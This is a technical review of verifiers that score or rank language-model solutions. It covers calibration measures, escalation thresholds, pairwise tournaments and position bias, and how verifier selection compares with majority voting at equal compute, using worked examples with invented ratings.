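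RLCR doesn't need a second model, but on math a separate classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, and both had a calibration error of 0.10. RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC only after an extra stage of training on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, and that version lost accuracy on other subjects.

They also added up the model's confidence in contradictory answers, which should total at most 1. The totals stayed close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but exceeded 1 on other datasets, so the model was overconfident in some of those answers. Garg and colleagues report no such check.

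### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram, the usual way to show calibration, groups predictions by stated confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each group. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error is the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, usually over ten groups, with each group weighted by its number of predictions.

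The Brier score needs no groups, and it also rewards discrimination. The eight invented scores for Tim's problem rank every correct candidate above every wrong one, but they are not extreme enough, with correct candidates scoring 0.60 to 0.85 and wrong ones 0.10 to 0.35. Their calibration error is 0.26 and their Brier score is 0.075. Giving all eight candidates 0.375, the share that are correct, would lower the calibration error to zero but make the Brier score much worse, at 0.234. Ye and colleagues split the Brier score into parts for calibration and discrimination, and found that GRPO's division had mainly damaged calibration.

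Garg and colleagues provide a reliability diagram but no calibration error or Brier score. Before training, Qwen3-8B rated nearly everything 10, and accuracy was about 50% whatever the rating. After training, the ratings cover much more of the scale, and accuracy follows the line for perfect calibration much more closely. This is real progress, but from a very poor starting point. If every rating is 10 and half the responses are correct, both the calibration error and the Brier score are 0.5. Rating everything 5 would cut them to 0 and 0.25 without any ability to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The rise in accuracy with the rating is therefore stronger evidence of progress than the improved calibration.

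Computing a summary number would also require deciding what probability each rating represents. If the reference line is v/10, a verifier that maximized its reward would deviate from the line, because responses it rates 8.75 should be correct 80% of the time. If the line is 0.1 + 0.08v, the same verifier would match it except at the two ends.

A verifier that is well calibrated on one set of problems may not be on another. In Damani and colleagues' study, the separate classifiers had calibration errors of 0.07 to 0.10 on the kinds of problems they were trained on and 0.24 to 0.33 on new kinds. RLCR also got worse, reaching 0.21 on new datasets after training on question answering and 0.25 after training on math. The Cerebras verifier was trained on problems with numerical answers and on programming exercises, so its ratings may need rechecking on other kinds of problems.

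Difficulty matters even within one type of problem. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-Chat score GPT-4o-mini's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The last column below shows the Brier score a verifier would get by giving every solution the same score, equal to the share of solutions that are correct.

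| Difficulty | Solutions correct | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 92.2% | 0.88 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Level 3 | 82.7% | 0.84 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Level 5 | 47.9% | 0.74 | 0.203 | 0.250 |

The verifier's Brier score was lowest on the easiest problems, but only there did it do worse than a constant prediction. It was too pessimistic on those problems: the average scores that Kiyani and colleagues report for right and wrong solutions imply an overall average of about 86%, although 92% of the solutions were correct. On the hardest problems it did better than the constant prediction, even though it was worst at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The verifier, DeepSeek-Chat, was prompted but not trained for the task, so these figures do not predict how the Cerebras verifier would do. They do show why a Brier score means little without the share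 of solutions that are correct.

### Accept, reject or escalate

Calibration is most useful when a system can call on a more reliable but more expensive check, such as a human expert. Kiyani and colleagues worked out the best policy for this situation. The system can accept an answer, reject it, or escalate it to the expensive check. Let escalation cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost a, and rejecting a correct one cost b. If the verifier's score w is a calibrated probability, accepting costs a(1 − w) on average and rejecting costs bw. The system should choose whichever of the three costs is lowest, which produces two thresholds:

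- reject if w is below 1/b
- accept if w is above 1 − 1/a
- escalate anything in between

Suppose running the resource-intensive check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 10, and rejecting a correct one has a loss of 4. The system should reject an answer if its probability of being correct is below 25%, accept it if the probability is above 90%, and escalate otherwise. If the losses from mistakes are small enough that the rejection threshold is higher than the acceptance threshold, escalation is never worthwhile.

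An operator who treated v/10 as the probability that an answer is correct would accept a Cerebras rating of 9.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 86%. Accepting such an answer costs 1.4 on average, more than the check it avoids. If accepting a wrong answer cost 50, the upper threshold would be 98%, and a rating of 10 would not be enough to tell whether a response had passed it.

Reducing the number of resource-intensive checks requires scores that are both calibrated and often close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. Calibration alone is not enough because even a constant score can be calibrated. On MATH, DeepSeek-Chat's scores were on average 0.47 away from one half at level 2 and 0.36 at level 5, so more of the hard problems fell into the middle region.

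A system can also find its thresholds by trial and error when the scores are not calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm lets the user limit the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of correct answers rejected, then adjusts the two thresholds whenever a resource-intensive check shows whether an answer is correct. It occasionally sends even confident cases to this check, because errors among them would otherwise go undetected. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every move this way solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 checks each. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the lightweight verifier alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8.

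These savings came from learned thresholds, so they do not show that calibration itself helps. With calibrated ratings, the operator could set the thresholds from the costs alone, before running any expensive checks. The algorithm's error limits also apply only to the average over all decisions, so it can meet them while accepting too many wrong answers on one type of problem.

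## Scoring candidates in pairs or one at a time

The Cerebras verifier reads two candidates at a time and gives each its own rating. Single scoring, with one candidate per prompt, is simpler and leaves more room for each candidate. Pairs may help because a second solution can reveal an error that the verifier misses when it sees only the first.

### What a second candidate reveals

A problem from HMMT, a student math competition, gives three equations in positive numbers x, y and z and asks for the smallest possible value of xyz. Replacing x, y and z with their reciprocals turns one solution into another, so xyz can be either 576 or 1/576. Anyone who assumes that x, y and z are all greater than 1 will find only 576.

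*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 solutions to this problem from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The right answer appeared 45 times and 576 appeared 67 times. The same model then rated one of the wrong solutions repeatedly. The solution got 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when rated alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials when rated in random groups of four. In one group trial, the model's reasoning started from the disagreement between the two answers and went on to the unjustified assumption.

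This works only if the candidates disagree. About 27% of random groups would contain no solution with the right answer. Buvanesh and colleagues do not say whether the three failures came from such groups.

Comparing candidates in pairs can also counter score saturation, where a verifier gives so many candidates the top mark that the scores no longer separate them. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a program must match each group with the first element in a list that divides the group's size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small open model, wrote 16 programs, four of them correct, and then rated each one alone. It gave 12 programs 10 out of 10, but only three of those were correct. That is 25%, the same share as among all 16, so the top mark was uninformative. Individual scoring led to the selection of a brute-force program that was too slow for large inputs, but when the model compared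 the programs in pairs, it chose a faster one that was correct.

Another remedy is to make the scores finer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) combines a more detailed scale with repeated ratings and separate criteria. Scores can still bunch, and *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that 139 of 180 scores from that method fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Bunching is less harmful than exact ties for best-of-n.

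*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) compared scoring in pairs with scoring one at a time on 500 pairs of programs, each with one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct program in 86.2% of pairs when it saw both. When it judged each program alone as correct or incorrect, both verdicts were right in only 59.2% of pairs. The two figures are not directly comparable, since random guessing would score 50% on the first test and 25% on the second. When single scoring failed, it usually accepted both programs. If a coin toss settled such ties, single scoring would choose the correct program about 79% of the time, so the real gap is closer to 7 points than to 27.

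Comparing candidates in pairs can also mislead. In another of Singh and colleagues' examples, all 16 programs got a 10 when rated one at a time, and pairwise comparison ranked the only correct one last. In a third example, it favored an elaborate bug fix that spanned two files over a short one that worked. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more complex fix can look more thorough next to a simpler one.

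### How V1-Infer ranks candidates

V1-Infer, the selection method of Singh and colleagues, turns a limited number of paired ratings into a ranking. The model that wrote the candidates also compares them, without extra training. It rates both members of a pair from 1 to 10, and the higher rating wins. Each comparison gets a weight based on the gap between the two ratings:

w = max(|r₁ − r₂| / 9, 0.1)

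A 10 against a 1 has a weight of 1, while a tie has the minimum weight of 0.1. A candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

score = Σ(w × result) / Σw

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

The method chooses its pairs in two phases. The coverage phase pairs candidates at random in the first round, then matches those with similar scores until every candidate has faced at least two opponents. The second phase follows the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where players meet others with similar records. It sorts the candidates by score and pairs each one with the closest-scoring of the next eight in the ranking. The method favors close matches because comparing a strong candidate with a weak one has a predictable result and so adds little information.

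Suppose four candidates for Tim's cable problem go through three rounds. Candidates A and C have the right answer, 34, while B has 42 and D has 30. The ratings are invented.

| Round | Pair | Ratings | Weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random) | A and B | 9, 3 | 0.67 | A |
| 1 (random) | C and D | 6, 7 | 0.11 | D |
| 2 (coverage) | A and D | 9, 2 | 0.78 | A |
| 2 (coverage) | B and C | 3, 8 | 0.56 | C |
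| 3 (Swiss) | A and C | 9, 9 | 0.10 | tie |
| 3 (Swiss) | D and B | 4, 3 | 0.11 | D |

The scores develop as follows:

| Candidate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (34) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| B (42) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C (34) | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| D (30) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

After two rounds, C and D each have one win and one loss, so an ordinary win rate would put both at 0.5. The weights rank C above D because C won clearly and lost narrowly, while D did the opposite. V1-Infer returns candidate A.

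### How much pairing helps

Singh and colleagues compared V1-Infer with single scoring on the same candidates and the same 1-to-10 scale. With 16 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, pairing raised accuracy on CodeContests from 66.1% to 73.3%, a gain of 12 out of 165 competitive programming problems. On HMMT it raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but that is only three of 30 problems. They also tested both methods on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects, with eight candidate fixes per bug from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The verifier received only the report and the proposed code changes. Pairing resolved 33.3% of the bugs, single scoring 28.3%, and taking the first candidate 26.3%.

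In these tests, single scoring used 16 calls to rate 16 candidates once each, while V1-Infer made up to 48 comparisons. To correct for this difference, Singh and colleagues also compared the methods at 64 calls in total, including the calls used to write candidates. With single scoring, the model wrote and rated 32 candidates. With V1-Infer, it wrote 16 and made 48 comparisons. Average accuracy on the programming benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct was about 33% for single scoring and 45% for V1-Infer. However, a paired call is longer than a single one, so an equal number of calls still does not mean equal computation.

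Single scoring was also at a disadvantage because it had only one rating per candidate. When several candidates tied at 10, the method took the first in the list. Averaging several single ratings of each candidate would break many of these ties without any pairwise comparison.

Buvanesh and colleagues ran that fairer test, using the V1 code, two small models and 128 candidates per problem. When scoring candidates one at a time, they rated each candidate repeatedly, at the same dollar cost as the other methods. Their own method, SCORPIO, divides the candidates into random groups of four, rates each group in one call, repeats this with new groups and averages the ratings. On HMMT and a set of logic puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better alternative. On the 131 programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6, all the methods reached similar peak accuracy. Much of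 the advantage that Singh and colleagues found on programming may therefore have come from collecting more ratings.

### Choosing the opponents

The two studies also differ on whether the tournament helps. Singh and colleagues found that V1-Infer solved 76.3% of LiveCodeBench v6, five problems more than random pairing, which solved 72.5%. In the later study, random groups matched or beat the tournament.

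Buvanesh and colleagues explain their result by splitting ranking errors into two parts. For a given pair of one right and one wrong candidate, let p be the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. Since p = p² + p(1 − p), they treat the first term as squared bias and the second as variance. More ratings push p toward 0 if the right candidate has the higher average rating, and toward 1 if the wrong one does. The variance disappears in both cases, but in the second case adding more ratings can't correct the ranking.

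V1-Infer had higher variance than random grouping, probably because similar candidates are harder to compare consistently. Its variance was higher even when the random groups contained only two candidates, so group size does not explain the difference. V1-Infer's tournament had lower bias on LiveCodeBench, which may be why it looked better in the original test. Single scoring had higher bias than group scoring, but groups of eight had higher bias on LiveCodeBench than smaller groups, so the best group size is a compromise.

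None of these schemes reached coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. Random grouping leveled off an average of 14.3 points below it across the two models and three benchmarks. After 20 rounds of rating, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the remaining ranking error, so further rounds would have helped little.

Changing the verifier helped more than random grouping. When Qwen3.5-4B rated its own programs on LiveCodeBench, the selected program was correct 57.0% of the time, compared with 71.6% when GPT-OSS-20B rated the same programs. That gain of 14.6 percentage points is about twice the largest gain from random grouping.

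### Training one model to write and compare

Singh and colleagues' method, V1-PairRL, trains one model both to write programs and to judge pairs of them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems for 150 steps, sampling eight outputs per problem. With V1-PairRL, four of these outputs were programs and four were judgments of pairs, excluding pairs in which both programs were wrong. For one control model, all eight outputs were programs. For another, four were programs and four were judgments of single programs.

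With 16 candidates and 32 comparisons, V1-PairRL solved 53.9% of LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 47.4% for the model that used single scoring for both training and selection. Because these models differed in both training and selection, a cleaner test is to compare V1-PairRL with a control trained only to write programs, using V1-Infer to select for both. V1-PairRL led that control by 3.6 points on one LiveCodeBench set. Without any selection, it led by 2.7 to 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 8.7 on CodeContests. Most of its advantage on LiveCodeBench therefore seems to come from writing better programs, and only a small part from judging them better.

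V1-PairRL, which trained by judging pairs of its own latest programs, did better on every benchmark than a version that trained on pairs of programs written before training began.

### The costs of pairing

The number of possible pairs among n candidates is n(n − 1)/2, which is 120 for 16 candidates and 8,128 for 128. V1-Infer avoids this growth by limiting its budget to three comparisons per candidate, but a fixed limit may be too low for large pools. In simulations on ten hard programming problems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues found that the best number of opponents for each candidate was about n/2. That is about half of all possible pairs, so the total number of comparisons still grows with the square of n.

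Scoring in pairs also requires fitting two solutions into one prompt, so Garg and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning from their training data. Buvanesh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B summarize its solutions before rating them, because that model does not separate its reasoning from its final solution. A summary saves space but may omit a faulty step.

The most serious problem with scoring in pairs is that the verdict can depend on which solution comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 44.4% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that V1-PairRL starts from. On summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of forced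 choices, depending on the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second summary in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost no preference in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Judging summaries is partly a matter of taste, so these rates may not carry over to math. *Tampered ML* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models can check correctness, because it asks them to choose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Models often chose correctly in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its reasons for the correct choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, so the order affected whether it found the flaw. On items they got right in both orders, several models still reported lower confidence when the sound design came second. A similar effect in the Cerebras verifier would make its probabilities depend on the arbitrary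 order of the candidates in the prompt.

Neither Garg and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues report a test with the order of the candidates swapped. The Cerebras verifier improved on pairs with one correct response whether that response came first or second, which makes an extreme position bias unlikely but does not show that the same pair would get the same ratings in either order. As published, V1-Infer's Swiss rounds list the higher-ranked candidate first, with no mention of shuffling. If the model favors the first candidate, these rounds would tend to confirm the existing ranking.

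Zhou, Chai and colleagues randomize the order of the candidates, which keeps position bias from consistently favoring one of them but leaves noise in each comparison. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the ratings removes more of the bias but takes twice as many judgments. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that training can also reward verdicts that agree in both orders. It also notes that order matters most when the two candidates are close in quality, and a Swiss tournament is designed to pair such candidates.

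Scoring candidates one at a time avoids this problem, but the results can still depend on the arbitrary order of the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering a scoring rubric changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### A winner may still be wrong

A win rate measures how a candidate compares with its opponents, so some candidate ranks first even if all of them are wrong. In the worked example, D beats B 4 to 3, although both ratings suggest a wrong answer. If B and D were the only candidates, V1-Infer would give D a perfect score of 1.

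Some prompts have the model only compare the candidates. Zhou, Chai and colleagues tell the model to choose the program that needs fewer changes if both look incorrect. The prompt in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) allows "no preference" when two solutions are equally good or equally flawed, so that verdict can mean both are right or both are wrong.

The Cerebras verifier's two ratings keep this information. Two candidates rated 9 each are tied, and so are two rated 1 each, but a system can accept an answer from the first pair and generate new candidates after the second. V1-Infer also collects separate ratings but uses only the gap between them. It could also keep the average rating, which in the example is 9 for A and 3 for B.

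Average ratings need their own calibration check, because a candidate's rating can depend on the candidates it is compared with. The wrong HMMT solution averaged 9.95 when rated alone and 2.60 when rated in groups. Buvanesh and colleagues average ratings but test only how well the averages rank candidates, not whether they work as probabilities.

### Reading all the candidates together

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a discriminative verifier that processes all candidates together and gives each a probability of being correct. The verifier is a single neural-network layer that takes as input the generator's hidden states, the internal numbers the generator computes while writing each final answer. The layer can combine information within one candidate, among candidates with the same answer, and across the whole set. The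 team trained it with a logarithmic loss on 64 solutions to each of only 224 problems.

Given 64 candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new verifier chose a correct answer on 58.7% of problems from AMC 12, an American high-school math competition, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that scored candidates separately. On AIME problems, the new verifier's Brier score was about half that of a small classifier that scored one candidate at a time. A version of the new verifier restricted to one candidate did no better than that classifier, so the improvement came from having the other candidates as input.

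The verifier learned, in part, to use how often the candidates agreed. In a test with 16 candidates, blocking the connections among those with the same answer raised the Brier score from 0.038 to 0.045, while blocking the connections across the whole set raised it only to 0.040. The verifier thus works partly as a learned form of weighted voting, whereas a model writing a comparison can look for the step where two solutions diverge.

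Kim and colleagues also compared their verifier with GenSelect, a method that prompts a language model to read all the candidates and name the best. With 16 candidates, the verifier was right on 46.2% of AIME problems and GenSelect on 35.6%. The verifier took 0.006 seconds per group, and GenSelect took about 130 seconds. But GenSelect used the same small model that generated the candidates, with no training as a judge, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained explanatory verifier would perform.

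The gains over scoring candidates separately became consistent only at 16 or more candidates. Computation grows with the square of the number of candidates, although splitting large pools into groups of 64 keeps it manageable. The verifier also needs access to the generator's hidden states, which companies usually don't provide if they offer a model only through an online service.

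## Verifier selection against majority voting at equal cost

Checking candidates takes computation that could instead produce more candidates, so a fair test gives majority voting the same total compute budget. Garg and colleagues report that their verifier matches or beats voting while using fewer tokens. Studies that include all the computation used for checking often find the opposite, especially at small budgets. The results differ mainly because of how much checking each system does and which kind of voting it is compared with.

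### The Cerebras retry rule

Garg and colleagues use the verifier to decide when to stop sampling. The generator produces two candidates and the verifier rates them. If it rates both as wrong, the generator produces more until the verifier accepts one or the number of candidates reaches a limit, k. Majority voting always generates k candidates.

In the original table for Tim's cable problem, the first two candidates answer 42 and 34, with scores of 0.30 and 0.85. If the retry rule accepts any score above 0.5, it stops at the second candidate and returns 34, the right answer. An eight-sample vote requires six more candidates and returns 42.

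The retry rule was more accurate than voting at low k and about as accurate at high k. It used "1–3× fewer tokens", which presumably means that voting used one to three times as many. When Qwen3-32B, a model four times the verifier's size, generated the candidates, the rule reached an accuracy of 0.77 on AIME 2025 (about 23 of the 30 problems) with 75% of the tokens that voting used.

Garg and colleagues do not say which ratings count as a rejection, or what the system returns if the verifier rejects all k candidates. They also do not say whether the token counts include the verifier's output, which matters most for comparing the compute each method uses.

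### Why two votes are no better than one

The advantage at low k is partly a result of how voting works. Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p. Two candidates are both right with probability p², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p). When only one is right, the vote is tied, and a random choice is correct half the time. The accuracy of a two-sample vote is therefore

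p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

With k = 2 candidates and ties broken at random, majority voting has the same accuracy as a single attempt, p. A verifier that picks the right candidate from a mixed pair (one right, one wrong) with probability d beats the vote by 2p(1 − p)(d − ½). Any verifier that does better than chance will therefore look like an improvement on voting at k = 2.

With p = 0.6 and d = 0.85, for example, the verifier is right 76.8% of the time and the vote is right 60%. But the verifier also has to write a judgment, and if that takes as much compute as writing a solution, the vote could use the same compute for a third candidate. Three votes are right 64.8% of the time if all wrong candidates share one answer, and 74.4% if they all differ. The verifier's lead then falls from 17 points to between 2 and 12.

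### Counting the cost of checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting and generative verification on the same budget. They measure compute in units of one solution:

C = S(1 + λV)

Here S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The formula assumes that the same model writes the solutions and checks them, and that compute is proportional to the tokens it writes. With 16 solutions, 32 checks of each and λ = 2, the total is 16 × (1 + 64) = 1,040 units of compute. Voting on the same 16 solutions takes 16 units.

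One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write checks, averaged its verdicts on each solution, and returned the solution with the highest average. This method matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. When measured by total compute, however, it needed 8 times as much as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

| Generator | Test | Compute to match voting | Compute for the gain shown | Gain over voting |
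|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Singhi and colleagues used only 128 problems from MATH, so a gain of 3.8 percentage points is about five problems. A gain of 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one problem. The agreement across models is stronger evidence than any single result.

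Verification becomes worthwhile at high compute budgets because voting stops improving. On MATH, voting leveled off at about 128 solutions, after which extra compute helped only when used for verification. The gains from verification were largest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% at MATH's top difficulty level. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

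Even when checking is worthwhile, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution as the budget increases. Singhi and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, it is best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

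Their selection method ignored how many candidates shared an answer, and so threw away the information that makes voting work.

### Combining votes with verdicts

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) combines a verifier's verdicts with the vote count among sampled answers. The verifier is a generative model from ByteDance, trained with PPO on a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Shi and Jin left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because these could teach the verifier to judge a problem's difficulty instead of the solution. Training raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 62.5% to 94.5%, and taking the majority of 64 verdicts raised it to 97.5%. AIME 2025 is the fairer test, because Shi and Jin also used AIME 2024 to choose the final version of the model. Accuracy on AIME 2025 with repeated verdicts was about 96.0%.

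Each verdict is only a yes or a no, so a graded score comes from averaging several. Their selection rule, pessimistic verification, then gives each distinct answer a a score:

score(a) = r(a) − α ln(NM) / (N_a M + 1)

N is the number of solutions, and M is the number of verdicts on each. N_a is the number of solutions that end in answer a, and r(a) is their average verdict. The subtracted term penalizes answers that few solutions reach, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The rule uses only the verdicts when α = 0 and becomes majority voting when α is very large.

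Suppose the verifier mistakenly gives 0.95 to candidate 4, the only one that answers 30 in Tim's problem, and the other scores stay as they were in the original table. With N = 8 and M = 1, the answers score as follows:

| Answer | Solutions | Average verdict | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (right) | 3 | 0.72 | 0.66 | **0.46** | −1.88 |
| 42 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.07 | **−1.80** |
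| 30 | 1 | 0.95 | **0.85** | 0.43 | −4.25 |

A weak penalty results in choosing the single overrated solution, and a strong one results in choosing the majority's wrong answer. The middle setting gives the right answer, 34, but only narrowly. Weighted voting also gives 34 and needs no penalty setting. Its totals are 2.15 for 34, 1.10 for 42 and 0.95 for 30.

On AIME 2025, Shi and Jin used solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was right 54.2% of the time in a single attempt. Pessimistic verification reached 70.0% with 16 times the compute, and 83.3% with 256 solutions and 64 verdicts on each. Plain voting leveled off at 70%, so more votes could not have solved the four additional problems out of 30. Solving them took a very large amount of compute, with 16,384 verdicts per problem. On four problems, only one of the 256 solutions was correct, and Heimdall selected it for one of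 those problems.

The formula depends on the product N_a M, so it applies the same penalty to one solution with 16 verdicts as to 16 solutions with one verdict each. That penalty is too small for the single solution if the verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of one model's wrong answers to MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. More verdicts on such an answer would mostly repeat the error.

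### What a discriminative verifier costs

Montgomery and colleagues applied both combined methods with a discriminative verifier of only 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to score correct solutions above wrong ones, then used it to choose among 32 solutions from the same generator that Shi and Jin used. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveBench Math is designed to keep its test questions out of training data.

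| Accuracy with 32 candidates | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The improvements over voting are small, from 0.5 to 2.5 points, but they appear on all four benchmarks and require very little extra compute. On AIME 2025, scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the compute needed to write them. Writing them took 24 minutes, and scoring them took 1.66 seconds. Checking each solution once with Heimdall used over 50% more compute than writing them all, and checking each twice took 57 minutes.

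The combined methods perform best because votes and scores fail in different ways. Voting limits the effect of a single overrated solution, and low scores for a mistake the generator keeps making can change the result of a close vote. A small verifier that performs worse than voting can still improve the result when its scores are combined with the votes.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, give a formal reason for adding up scores. If each score is the true probability that a solution is correct, the totals estimate how the generator's correct solutions divide among the answers, so calibration is important. The Cerebras conversion, p = 0.1 + 0.08v, counts a rating of 0 as 0.1 of a vote. Ten solutions rated 0 with the same answer would total 1.0 and outvote one solution rated 10, which counts as 0.9. With v/10, the ten solutions would total 0 and the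 one rated 10 would count as 1. Garg and colleagues do not report a test of weighted voting, so which conversion works better is an open question.

A discriminative verifier can add a little or a lot of compute relative to generation, depending on its size relative to the generator and on how much of each solution it reads. Montgomery and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with a 32-billion-parameter generator and removed the hidden reasoning from the solutions. Fadeeva and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter verifier with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The table shows accuracy averaged over five reasoning benchmarks and estimated compute per problem, in trillions of operations.

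| Method | Samples | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 5 | 53.0% | 9.1 |
| Plain voting | 25 | 56.2% | 44.6 |
| Weighted voting | 5 | 54.5% | 52.0 |
| Weighted voting | 25 | 59.4% | 253.1 |

Weighted voting with five samples used more compute than plain voting with 25 and was less accurate. With 25 samples, weighting raised accuracy by 3.2 points, but the same compute could have produced about 140 plain votes, which Fadeeva and colleagues did not test. Their own method uses the verifier to accept or reject each step as the solution is generated. It reached 63.1% accuracy with 290.2 trillion operations, so guiding the generator was a better use of a large amount of compute than scoring its finished solutions.

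Latency comparisons can also mislead. Montgomery and colleagues report that their combined methods beat Heimdall by as much as 15.3 points when both get 13.8 minutes. According to their timings, that is just long enough to write one solution and have Heimdall check it twice, so Heimdall has no choice of solutions, while the small verifier can choose among 16. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall can choose among about four solutions, the lead is only 2.8 points. With two checks per solution, Heimdall is ahead at budgets above about 22.5 minutes.

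### Where the Cerebras savings come from

The Cerebras result is compatible with these findings because the retry rule does little checking. One judgment covers two candidates, so a problem that ends after the first pair takes 2 + λ units of compute, or 3 if a judgment is as long as a solution. In the setup of Singhi and colleagues, checking two candidates 32 times each at λ = 2 would take 130 units, including generating the candidates.

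Early stopping provides the rest of the savings. Iyengar simulated a similar rule on CodeContests, using public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first accepted program kept the success rate about the same and cut spending by 5% to 25%. The savings were modest because no model solved most of the problems, so the system often used its whole budget. Qwen3 solves most AIME problems, so the verifier can accept a candidate early, which saves more.

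But majority voting can stop early too. A 16-sample vote is decided once one answer has nine votes. On a problem that the generator solves 90% of the time, this takes about ten samples, over a third fewer, with no verifier and no change in the result. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* compares its own stopping rule with early-stopping voting at the same expected number of samples. Garg and colleagues compare their rule only with a vote that always uses all k samples.

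That choice matters most at high k. Once voting accuracy levels off, a smaller vote would be just as accurate and use fewer tokens, so some of the reported savings may come only from setting k larger than necessary. A comparison with equal token budgets would give voting the number of tokens that the retry rule actually used.

It is also unclear whether the comparison counts the verifier's tokens. At k = 2, both methods generate two candidates, so the retry rule must use more tokens than voting if the verifier's tokens are included. If the reported range of "1–3×" includes k = 2, its lower end suggests that Garg and colleagues counted only the generator's tokens. Leaving out the verifier's tokens would matter less when Qwen3-32B generates the candidates, because each token from the 8-billion-parameter verifier takes about a quarter as much compute.

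### Comparisons from late 2026

A system can also reduce checking by calling the verifier only when candidates disagree. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) sampled four solutions to each problem from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. If the answers differed, a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, read one solution for each distinct answer and chose among them. On GSM8K, the four samples agreed on 74.1% of problems, so those needed no check.

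| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-sample vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| With GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Extra tokens | 21% | 49% | 69% |

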